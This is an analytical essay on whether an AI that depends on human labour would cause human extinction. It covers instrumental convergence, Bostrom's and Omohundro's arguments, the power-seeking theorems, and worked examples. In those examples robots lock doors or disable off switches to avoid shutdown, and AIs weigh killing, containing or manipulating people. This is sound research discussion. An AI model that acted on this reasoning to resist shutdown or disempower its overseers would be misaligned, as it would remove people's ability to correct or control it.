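# Would an AI That Needs People Wipe Them Out? The Self-Destruction Objection to AI Extinction Scenarios

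## Would killing everyone be suicide for an AI?

Some researchers argue that a future AI system could kill everyone because people stood in the way of its goals, even if it did not hate them. The self-destruction objection to this argument is that an AI would not kill everyone, because doing so would destroy what keeps it running. People build, power and repair the computers that AI systems run on. If everyone died, nobody would run the power stations or replace broken parts, and the AI would eventually stop too.

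The objection responds to an argument that is mostly about misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, and an AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its developers or users intended. For instance, a company might try to train a system to cure diseases and end up with one that pursues high scores on the company's tests for cures. A goal here is an outcome that the system reliably picks its actions to bring about. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal, as when a person saves money to buy a house. Staying in operation would be an instrumental goal for an AI with almost any long-running project, because it can't finish the project if it stops running. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different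 final goals would share some instrumental goals, including staying in operation.

Extinction means the death of every human being. An AI takeover means AI systems gain control over the world's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Public discussion tends to conflate the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* pointed out in September 2026 that people who give a "p(doom)", their personal guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control. Elon Musk has put his at around 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. The self-destruction objection applies most directly to whatever part of these estimates refers to extinction, because an AI that seized control but kept the engineers working would not be destroying itself.

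The objection also does not apply to a self-sufficient AI, meaning a set of AI systems, robots and industry that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died.

### How people put the objection

The simplest version of the objection is that AIs and humans live in symbiosis, and a species that wipes out its partner dies with it. People do not exterminate the plants and animals they eat, or try to get rid of mitochondria, the structures that supply their cells with energy. AI also depends on humans more than they depend on it, since humanity managed without AI until recently and AI has never managed without humanity. On this view, a rational AI would take that imbalance into account. If it wanted to learn and grow, it would need to survive, and so would have a reason to cooperate. An AI willing to destroy itself would have to fight both humanity and all the AIs that had reasons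 to survive.

Depending on something is a reason to preserve it only until there is a substitute. People depended on horses for transport until cars did the job better, and then the number of horses fell steeply. Uber depended on human drivers while it spent years trying to develop cars that would do without them. Dependence is also no reason to treat something well in the meantime, as the lives of farm animals show. Nobody has a replacement for mitochondria, so the comparison with them is reassuring only if human labour is more like mitochondria than like horses, which is disputed.

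Jeffrey Heninger makes the case more carefully in a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future effects of AI. He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the extinction argument, who wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead at once. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict. "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI [transformative AI]", he writes, because if everyone died in something like the present economy, the AI would also lose the electricity grid and the chip industry.

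He then considers the objection that a very capable AI could work out how to run everything by itself. He says it might, but it could not be confident of that without trying. Much of the chip industry depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that workers have not written down. Robots with hands as good as human hands would help a great deal but would not guarantee success, because most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. An AI that killed everyone before testing whether it could replace them would be risking its own survival.

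With this reply, Heninger's claim changes. He began by treating the AI's self-destruction as close to certain, but by the end of the post he describes a "potential murder-suicide", in which self-destruction is only a risk. The later claim is easier to defend but weaker, because an agent can have good reason to take a risk when the alternative is worse. Heninger also considers an AI that persuades or enslaves the people with the relevant skills until it has those skills itself. Such an AI would take over first and might kill everyone later. Heninger thinks it would be hard to get the cooperation of so many people in so many places, but he does not rule it out.

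Another version of the objection makes full automation a precondition for extinction. An AI whose goals required its own survival would kill everyone only once it had robots to run the data centres, power stations, chip factories, mines, lorries and repair shops, and people no longer did anything important in the economy. Replacing all human labour looks expensive and risky, and the AI would have an easier alternative. It could keep a cryptocurrency wallet, earn some money through remote work or fraud, and quietly pay its own server bills. People can already repair power lines, and they will do it for wages. The AI would therefore have a stake in human society continuing.

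The first half of this version seems close to right, at least for an AI that avoids gambles. The second half assumes that the AI would have to pay for the automation. But companies have their own reasons to replace expensive workers with machines, and if they succeed, an AI could find most of the automation already in place.

### The five premises

Put the versions together and the argument looks like this:

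1. AI runs on human labour.
2. This will stay true.
3. Killing everyone would end that labour, and so end the AI.
4. A capable AI would know this.
5. It would care enough about continuing to hold back.

Therefore a capable AI would not kill everyone.

"Know" and "care" are shorthand. Premise 4 holds if the AI predicts that it would break down in a world without people. Premise 5 holds if its goals rank that outcome below others it could bring about. Neither premise requires the AI to have feelings or fear death.

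The conclusion needs all five premises. Without premise 1, the AI would not depend on people and the objection would not arise. Premise 3 can be false even if premise 1 is true. Suppose an AI had a stock of spare parts and enough robots to keep a few data centres going while it built the rest. It could then keep running after everyone died and human labour ended. It would not need a chip factory by then, as long as it had good reason to expect one before its chips wore out. Fuel and electricity would also go further because no one else would be using them.

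Premise 4 is probably true of a superintelligence, since forecasting its own maintenance needs is a cognitive task like any other. It is much less likely to hold for an AI with uneven abilities, which could be good enough at biology to design a pandemic but very bad at predicting what happens to a power grid three months after the last engineer dies. Such an AI might kill everyone and itself by mistake, and the objection does not rule this out.

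Without premise 5, the AI could foresee its own end and go ahead anyway. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task by Friday loses nothing if the power goes out on Saturday. Heninger accepts that his argument applies only to AIs with long-term goals, and he is not sure that transformative AI would have them. He adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources, which weakens the case that it would kill everyone. That seems fair, though it lowers the risk from such an AI without removing it. Heninger also points out that murder-suicide happens among humans, who are intelligent and generally want to live.

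Premise 2 is the easiest to overlook. "AI needs us, so it will not kill us" starts from a fact about the present and ends with a prediction about systems that do not exist yet. The prediction follows only if those systems will still need us, and the short form of the argument leaves that premise out. A defender of the symbiosis version may grant that AIs will one day manage without people, and then say that a child who grows up and leaves home does not murder its parents. That could be true, but it is a different argument. It concerns how an independent AI would behave, and no longer relies on AI needing people to run the power stations.

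A better defence of premise 2 treats it as a forecast about the order of events. Software can improve quickly, while building robots, mines and factories is slow, so AI may surpass human thinking long before it can replace human work. Evidence can bear on this forecast, but the forecast supports the objection only until AI can replace human work. If that takes thirty years, someone who wants to conclude that an AI would *never* kill everyone needs another reason for the time after.

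Premise 5 also depends on a comparison. Let *p* be the AI's chance of surviving if it kills everyone now, and *q* its chance if it leaves people alive. Suppose, for simplicity, that survival is the only difference between the two courses that matters to its goals. Then the AI does better by holding back only if *p* is smaller than *q*. In the bluntest form of the objection, *p* is zero. In Heninger's form, *p* is uncertain and probably low. But *q* is less than 1, because people might switch the AI off or build a second AI that disables it. If, for illustration, *p* is 5 per cent and *q* is 90 per cent, the AI does much better by holding back. But if people were certain to shut it down tomorrow, *q* would be close to zero, and killing everyone would give it a better chance of surviving, even with *p* at 5 per cent. So an AI could satisfy premise 1 completely, put great weight on its own survival,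 and still not hold back.

### The objection and its neighbours in public debate

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers some evidence, from one part of the debate, of how many people argue this way. It maps what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show with many guests from science and technology, have said about the risks of AI. Two language models separately broke each guest's case into a chain of a conclusion, the premises under it and the links between them, including premises the guest needed but left unspoken. A third model reconciled their results, and the researchers then grouped similar chains.

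The September 2026 revision of the study covers 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on extinction risk. The closest argument to the self-destruction objection appears in one chain, from one speaker. The speaker argues roughly that AI systems now and in the near future lack robustness, meaning they cannot survive, reproduce or sustain themselves without human infrastructure. On this view, superintelligence will arrive before robustness does, so even a very powerful AI would still depend on people. If civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would survive.

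This speaker's second step states premise 2 openly, as a forecast. The argument does not appeal to the AI's prudence; the AI fails to kill everyone because it breaks down, along with the civilisation that supports it, while some people are still alive. The argument therefore does not need premises 4 and 5, which is an advantage because it would also cover a reckless or badly informed AI. But it requires that killing the whole species be slow or difficult, so it has no answer to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone dies at once. It also allows for a catastrophe in which most people die.

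Two more popular arguments in the same material are easy to mistake for the self-destruction objection. Four speakers argued that a truly intelligent system would not pursue a single goal to the point of catastrophe, because anything clever enough to destroy the world would also be clever enough to reason about ethics and human values. Both this argument and the self-destruction objection can be summarized as the claim that killing everyone would be stupid. In the self-destruction objection, "stupid" means that it would defeat the AI's own purposes, while in the argument from wisdom it means that no wise being would have such purposes. The self-destruction objection therefore applies even to an AI with a petty final goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because a paperclip factory needs electricity too. The argument from wisdom is about which final goals a very intelligent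 system could have, so if it is sound, it would still apply to an AI that needed nobody.

Five speakers, the best known being the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that AI has no motive to threaten anyone. They reasoned that humans seek dominance because natural selection made them that way, whereas people design AI, so it has no built-in drive to dominate or to preserve itself. This argument is hard to combine with the self-destruction objection. If an AI does not care whether it survives, the prospect of its own destruction will not deter it, and premise 5 fails. Someone who accepts both arguments can reply that the AI has no *drive* to survive but would still protect itself as a means to its other goals. That reply rescues premise 5, but an AI that reasons this way might also conclude that people are an obstacle, so the claim that it has no motive to harm them would need a new defence.

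Six speakers denied premise 2 directly, making the pessimistic argument that humans will stop having any necessary role and that AI systems able to copy themselves and operate independently will take over as the dominant force on Earth. On this podcast, the prediction that AI will outgrow its need for people comes up more often than the idea that this need will protect people. The counts are too small to support much more than that. The guests are disproportionately academics and technology executives, and language models did the sorting, so different categories could give slightly different numbers. The objection may well be more common in online comment threads than among these guests.

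News coverage can overlook the issue too. The Axios explainer lists ways a rogue AI might cause a catastrophe, including biological weapons and a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure, but does not discuss who would keep the AI running afterwards. This is a particular problem for the cyberattack scenario, because that infrastructure includes the electricity grid that powers the AI's own data centres.

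## Why would an AI that does not hate people kill them?

The usual answer starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an AI's goal is, it has a reason to stay switched on and to gather resources such as electricity and money. The argument needs several more steps to reach the conclusion that everyone dies, and short versions often leave them out.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

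The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, guarding their goals against alteration, and acquiring resources.

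Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he assumes only that the robot pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. If someone turns the robot off, it can't play any more chess, so it will act to prevent that.

Suppose the robot chooses the action that gives it the most wins on average, weighting each possible outcome by its probability (economists call this maximising expected utility). It expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight, so doing nothing gives it an average of 900 wins. Locking the door to the room with the socket would stop the owner and take as long as winning five games, which leaves 995. The robot therefore locks the door, even though its calculation includes no fear of death.

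In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that if the robot believes its owner will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently, and that a score counting only chess games gives no negative weight to murder. Such a score gives no positive weight to murder either, so the robot will kill its owner only if killing leads to a higher score than the alternatives. A murder that brings the police to the house could lower the score a lot.

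Omohundro's argument for these drives applies to a system that has a model of the world around it, including its own power supply, and can choose actions there. Critics have called the drives fantasies, as in the title of Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018). That criticism is fair for an ordinary chess program, which only searches through moves on a board and cannot choose actions such as unplugging a computer or locking a door.

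In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so even without a programmed survival instinct, it has an incentive to disable its off switch and even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

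Russell thinks designers can remove this incentive. He proposes a robot that aims to satisfy human values without being sure what they are. If a person reached for the off switch, the robot would take that as evidence that it was about to do something the person did not want, so it would do better to let the person switch it off. The incentive to resist therefore depends on the robot treating its goal as settled.

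### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in its standard form. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses that do separate jobs.

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a position on one axis does not fix a position on the other. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be very skilled at these and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a system with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

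Bostrom's thesis is a reply to the argument from wisdom. He needs only to show that a system could plan extremely well while lacking whatever else moral understanding requires. He can accept that there are moral truths, and even that a fully rational being would act on them.

But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make any particular goal easy to install. An AI company doesn't pick a goal at random from all possible goals, and a system that learned from human writing might have picked up some concern for people. So someone who expects a real AI to be indifferent to humans needs a further argument about how training goes wrong.

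Instrumental convergence supplies the rest of Bostrom's case. He lists five instrumental goals:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can work on its goal later;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that its final goals stay the same, because a future version with different goals would not pursue the present ones;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
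- technological perfection, because better tools turn the same materials into more of what the agent is after;
- resource acquisition, because building things takes matter and energy.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. Most adults file a tax return, and doing so serves many different purposes, but nobody has a tax-return drive. An agent drops an instrumental goal once that goal stops being useful.

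He also qualifies the list. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine, as long as something with the same goals carries on. Resources are worth pursuing only when the benefit justifies the effort, so an agent without the technology to gather them easily, or to turn them into something useful, may often have no reason to try. Mathematicians and philosophers have since tried to establish how general these tendencies are, with disputed results, but even the informal version includes this tradeoff between effort and benefit.

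### What convergence leaves out

None of the five goals is to kill everyone. A person who wants money may earn it, borrow it or rob a bank, and wanting money doesn't determine which they choose. Omohundro's list of ways an AI might get resources from others includes trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) begin their argument in *Extinction Risks from AI* with the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people value, since ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. People need their bodies and their environment to survive, so enough disruption kills them. They may also object to disruption they could survive, which gives the AI a reason to wipe them out first.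 Finally, safeguards fail against a powerful enough agent, which could manipulate people, build other machines to act for it or break the barriers.

Kovarik and his co-authors take no position on whether the conclusion is true. They state it as a claim about a goal "pursued to the extreme" and do not estimate how far an AI would have to go before people died. This leaves room for the self-destruction objection, that an AI would break down for lack of spare parts before it reached that extreme.

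Extinction is also hard to bring about. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that catastrophe does not require malice, but note that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. An argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody stops the process and why no group survives it or adapts, and evidence that an AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough by itself.

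Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), thinks indifference is enough for an AI to kill people. On the Clearer Thinking podcast he said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says the book's central thesis remains unproven. The open questions, according to the review, include how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

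Soares's argument from indifference groups together several ways an AI could kill people. It might take the resources they need to survive, kill them because they are a threat, or make the planet uninhabitable by running its industry. These require different goals and different amounts of power, so it's a mistake to treat evidence for one as evidence for all.

### Taking what people live on

Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. Taken literally, this is a weak reason to kill anyone. The chemical energy in all human bodies would power today's world economy for only a day or two. The energy in every living thing on Earth, including trees, roughly equals the energy in three days of sunlight reaching the ground.

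Land is a better example. People use more than a third of the world's land to raise crops and animals. An AI that covered the fields with solar panels and factories would starve people without attacking anyone. In a more distant scenario, the AI builds so many solar collectors around the Sun that little light reaches the Earth, and the planet freezes.

One objection is that the AI could leave people alone and go to space, which holds far more matter and energy than the Earth. Defenders of the argument from indifference answer that it could use both the asteroids and the Earth, and that the Earth is worth using if taking it yields more resources than it uses up. The AI would also start on Earth, so it would have to build its first rockets and factories from materials within reach, many of which people are using.

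This requires a goal for which more resources are nearly always better, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. Bostrom argues that even an AI with the modest goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to check again and again that it had counted correctly, provided that getting them had no relevant downside for the AI. But each check is worth less than the one before, so even a small risk in fighting humanity for more computers would outweigh the gain.

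The AI must also give people's survival little or no weight. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up little by sparing the Earth. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive might be enough for it to do so. Whether an AI would have such a preference is a separate dispute.

The AI must also have the power to take the land against resistance and then use it without human help. If it still relied on people to run its power stations, taking the land would starve the workers it needed.

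### Removing a threat

An AI might also kill people because of what they could do to it. They could switch it off, as in the robot examples, or build a rival. A civilisation that has just built one superintelligence can probably build another, and the second might have goals that conflict with the first's.

This reasoning applies even to an AI that has a modest goal and doesn't need farmland or more atoms. The coffee robot only needs people not to interfere before it delivers the coffee. But the reasoning does require that people might interrupt the AI's pursuit of its goal, and that the AI treats the goal as settled, which the robot in Russell's proposal does not.

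But killing people is only one way to deal with the threat. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) treats the human power to override an AI as a disadvantage that the AI has a reason to reduce. The AI might remove the people who hold that power, but it might instead comply so that they have no wish to use it, make itself indispensable, or influence their decisions. Clark concludes that the incentive alone does not settle which option the AI chooses, because the choice also depends on what the AI would have to give up for each.

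Killing eight billion people would be a much harder way for an AI to avoid being switched off than the alternatives. Only a small number of people can shut down a given data centre, so the AI could bribe or deceive a few of them, or it could copy its software to computers elsewhere.

An AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival AI. This motive is wider, because the people who might build one could be anywhere. But they would need advanced chips and large data centres, which are easier to find and watch than people are. An AI could take control of those and leave everyone alive. The reply is that guarding against clever opponents for centuries is harder than getting rid of them once. That seems plausible for an AI that has only just gained an advantage over people, but much less so for one with millions of robots and copies of itself to do the guarding.

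So this danger is greatest when the AI is strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to contain them. At some of those levels of power, it might still need people. For instance, an AI that feared a rival could not simply destroy the chip factories if its own replacement chips came from them.

### Dying as a side effect of industry

An AI might also kill people without taking anything from them or treating them as a threat. People have driven many species to extinction by building on or polluting their habitat for reasons that had nothing to do with the animals. A rapidly growing machine economy could do the same to people.

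Waste heat is the easiest example to calculate, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever the machines are for. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, and the Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres. That works out to about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter much to the global climate. Now suppose energy use doubles every year.

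| Years of doubling | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 |
| 13 | 163,840 | 321 |

For comparison, the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air since about 1750 trap roughly 3.5 watts per square metre. Air pollution reflects some sunlight and brings the net human effect down to about 3. After six years, waste heat would be a little smaller than today's entire human-caused greenhouse effect, and would add to it. By the usual estimates of how strongly the climate responds, the extra heat would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C, which would do enormous damage but wouldn't kill everyone.

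After ten years the waste heat would be more than ten times the present greenhouse figure, and would eventually warm the Earth by at least 10°C. The warming would be nearer 30°C if today's estimates still held so far outside the range in which scientists have tested them. Farming would collapse over most of the world, though some people might survive near the poles or in cooled shelters. After thirteen years the waste heat would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 240 watts per square metre. On a crude estimate, the average surface temperature would then pass 80°C, and nobody could live without cooling machines.

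The assumption that energy use doubles every year is weak. World energy use has recently grown by 1 or 2 per cent a year, and at 2 per cent the first six doublings would take about 210 years. Doubling every year would require factories and robots that can very quickly build more factories and robots, without being slowed by shortages of workers or materials.

Fossil fuels would not last, since in the sixth year alone the machines would use about as much energy as all the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas contain. Solar panels on the ground could not supply enough energy either. At 20 per cent efficiency, panels covering all land and sea would produce about 37 watts per square metre, slightly less than the tenth year requires, and people would have run out of farmland long before then. Such panels would also add heat only where they are darker than what they cover, because they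 mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the surface anyway. The calculation therefore assumes nuclear power on a scale nobody has come close to, or sunlight that satellites collect in space and beam down.

The AI would have its own reasons to avoid overheating the planet, because chips and factories need cooling too. But machines can work in places where wheat can't grow, so the planet could get too hot for people well before it got too hot for the AI. The AI could avoid this by moving its industry into space or by slowing down. If it had no competitors, a year's delay would matter very little over a future of millions of years, and even slight concern for people could make the delay worthwhile. An AI in a race with another AI would lose much more by waiting. If both double in size every year, the one that pauses for a year ends up half the size of the other.

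An AI could kill people in this way without planning to, whatever its final goal, as long as the goal called for rapid growth and gave little weight to human life. But this would take more industrial power than the other two ways. The AI would also have to overcome resistance, since people who saw the temperature rising would try to shut the factories down, which would give it a reason to treat them as a threat.

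### People as a resource

This reasoning concerns what helps an AI reach its goal, and human labour can help. In Omohundro's 2013 version, the chess robot robs banks for the sake of chess, but it also wants money partly to hire human chess tutors. An AI that depends on engineers to keep its power on has a much stronger reason to keep them alive than the robot has to keep its tutors.

The self-destruction objection is therefore an application of instrumental convergence and can't refute it. Its first premise is that an AI with a long-running goal would try to stay in operation and protect the resources it needs. Its second is the fact that human work is one of those resources.

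The objection can still defeat the prediction of extinction for an AI that needs people, because which actions serve an instrumental goal depends on the circumstances. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. He says people might be able to arrange things so that promoting human welfare is its best way to get more digits. But its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate.

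On this account, the AI needs people for their work, and some people do far more of that work than others. It has a reason to keep a chip engineer alive, along with the farmers who feed the engineer and many others, but perhaps not everyone. That would be enough to prevent extinction but not mass death.

Depending on people also makes it harder for the AI to achieve its goal. Workers can strike, make mistakes or switch the AI off, and an AI that needs them can grow only as fast as they can work. Self-preservation and technological perfection, two of the five goals on Bostrom's list, therefore give the AI a reason to develop machines that can do the engineers' jobs, even while it has good reason to keep the engineers alive.

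## Do the theorems on power-seeking support the argument?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence. Some AI researchers replied that their argument projects human ambition onto machines. Since 2019 a few computer scientists and philosophers have tried to settle the question mathematically. They want to prove or refute roughly the hypothesis in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that capable agents that plan will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them reach their objectives.

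Most of the theorems are about agents that keep their options open. An AI that destroys itself has no options left, so the theorems give some support to the self-destruction objection as long as the AI needs people.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. In the model, the world has a finite number of possible states. At each step the agent takes an action and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state, and a discount rate sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

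The reward function represents the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues ask what optimal agents have in common across many reward functions.

They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount rate, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward an agent starting in *s* can collect. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two others has a power of 2/3,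 the average of the better of two draws.

The main results rest on symmetry. Suppose an agent can turn left or right, and everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, where it also has further options. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts makes right better. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, of all the ways to shuffle the same rewards among the states, at least as many favour that action as favour the alternative.

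The model represents shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, shutdown is its best choice only when the shutdown state has a higher reward than anywhere else it could settle. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown if there are several other places to settle. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck with one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

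It isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power. Turner and colleagues give an example with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen when a crossroads leads to three destinations and a shortcut leads straight to two of them. The crossroads offers more choice, but an agent that wants to arrive soon will usually take the shortcut.

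### A small case

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can move to any of *k* end states and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. The agent is patient, which means only the reward of its end state matters.

A patient agent will settle in whichever of the *k* + 1 end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and *k* of them lie beyond the hub, so the agent goes to the hub with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 3/4 when *k* is 3 and 9/10 when *k* is 9. A completely impatient agent would look only at the next state and choose the hub half the time.

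Shuffling the rewards gives the same answer. With *k* = 3, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. The highest reward falls on the single end state in 6 of them and on an end state beyond the hub in the other 18.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement that the agent be optimal with a weaker one, that it be "retargetable". An agent is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that sends the agent to the single end state can be matched with *n* settings that send it beyond the hub, none of them matched with any other, then at least *n* times as many settings send it beyond the hub as to the single end state. In the small case, *n* is 3.

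Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. An older learning method called DQN explores so badly that it never leaves the first room, so changing the rewards for the game's items can't redirect it to other rooms. With a method that explores well, changing the rewards can send the player almost anywhere. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so tend to produce agents that seek power.

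Their condition also covers a procedure that ignores rewards and picks an end state at random, since it too ends up beyond the hub three times in four. This is a reason for caution, because the 3/4 comes from the number of end states on each side, and an agent with no goals can produce it. If the agent picked its *actions* at random instead, it would go to the hub only half the time.

### With and without a need for people

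Turner and colleagues do not discuss an AI that depends on people, but the small case fits one quite well. If the AI would break down soon after the last engineer died, killing everyone leads to the single end state and leaving people alive leads to the hub. Leaving them alive is then the better choice with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is very close to 1 if there are hundreds of futures in which the AI could settle. So the theorem people cite to show that an AI would resist being switched off also implies that a dependent AI would usually avoid switching itself off by killing the people who maintain it.

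This assumes that leaving people alive is safe for the AI, but they might shut it down. As before, let *p* be its chance of surviving if it kills everyone and *q* its chance if it doesn't. Suppose that, whichever it does, surviving gives it a choice of the same *k* futures and failing to survive leads to the same end state. With probability *k*/(*k* + 1), at least one of those futures has a higher reward than the end state, and the AI then does best by choosing the action that gives it the better chance of surviving. That means sparing people if *p* is smaller than *q* and killing them if *p* is larger.

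If an AI needs people, *p* is low, and the objection holds unless people are almost certain to shut the AI down. If the AI is self-sufficient, *p* may be close to 1, while *q* stays lower as long as people can switch it off or build a rival. The count then favours killing everyone as strongly as it favoured sparing them in the first case.

But the case allows only two actions. A self-sufficient AI might also seize the data centres and chip factories and leave people alive but unable to interfere. If that were just as safe for the AI, it would leave the AI more options than extinction would, because the AI could still kill people later but could never bring them back. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about a robot in a room with a vase, where optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away because that would leave fewer options. People, unlike a vase, can also reduce the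 AI's options. On this reasoning, the theorems support an AI takeover more clearly than extinction, and support extinction only if containing people would be riskier or take more resources than killing them.

### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Philosophers have tested the same idea using decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He distinguishes the claim that power or money would be useful to the agent if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them, which are often confused. Gallow could do more of what he wants if he were a billionaire, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the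 milk by hoarding resources.

Gallow finds that random desires bias an agent's choices in three ways: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. The second is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow does not find that the agent is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. The biases he finds can also be small. If an agent has ten possible acts, it counts as favouring any act it has more than a 10 per cent chance of choosing, even if it will most likely do something else.

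This is consistent with the small case, in which the agent avoids the dead end three times in four, because it does so only for the choices beyond the hub. When *k* is 1, the agent can carry on but has no choice about what happens next, and the probability of choosing the hub drops to one half. In this model, survival matters only as a way to keep choosing. That is a problem for the self-destruction objection, because a dependent AI that people kept under very tight control might have so few choices that, by this count, it had hardly any reason to stay in operation.

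Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that agents will tend to seek power. He thinks earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings, so he uses decision trees in which the agent may rank the final outcomes in any order. He concludes that the claim has at least an element of truth. But he proves that we cannot always rank options by power unless we know something about the agent's final goals.

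This could matter for a dependent AI. Suppose there are ten possible futures, and the AI can safely bring about any one of three of them by cooperating with people. If it kills everyone, it has a 50 per cent chance of being able to choose any of the ten and a 50 per cent chance of breaking down, which is worth nothing to it. An AI that would be satisfied with nine of the ten will always find a good one among the three, so it cooperates. An AI that would be satisfied with only one of the ten will find it missing from the three in 70 per cent of cases, and then it does better to gamble, because cooperating gains it nothing. So neither option gives the AI more power for both goals.

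Tarsney argues that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The example supports this. If killing everyone were certain to give the AI a free choice among all ten futures, it could never do worse by killing them, provided its goals gave no weight to the deaths themselves. A self-sufficient AI is much closer to that position than one that depends on people. But Tarsney defends only this one step in the argument for catastrophe, and says he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.

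### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

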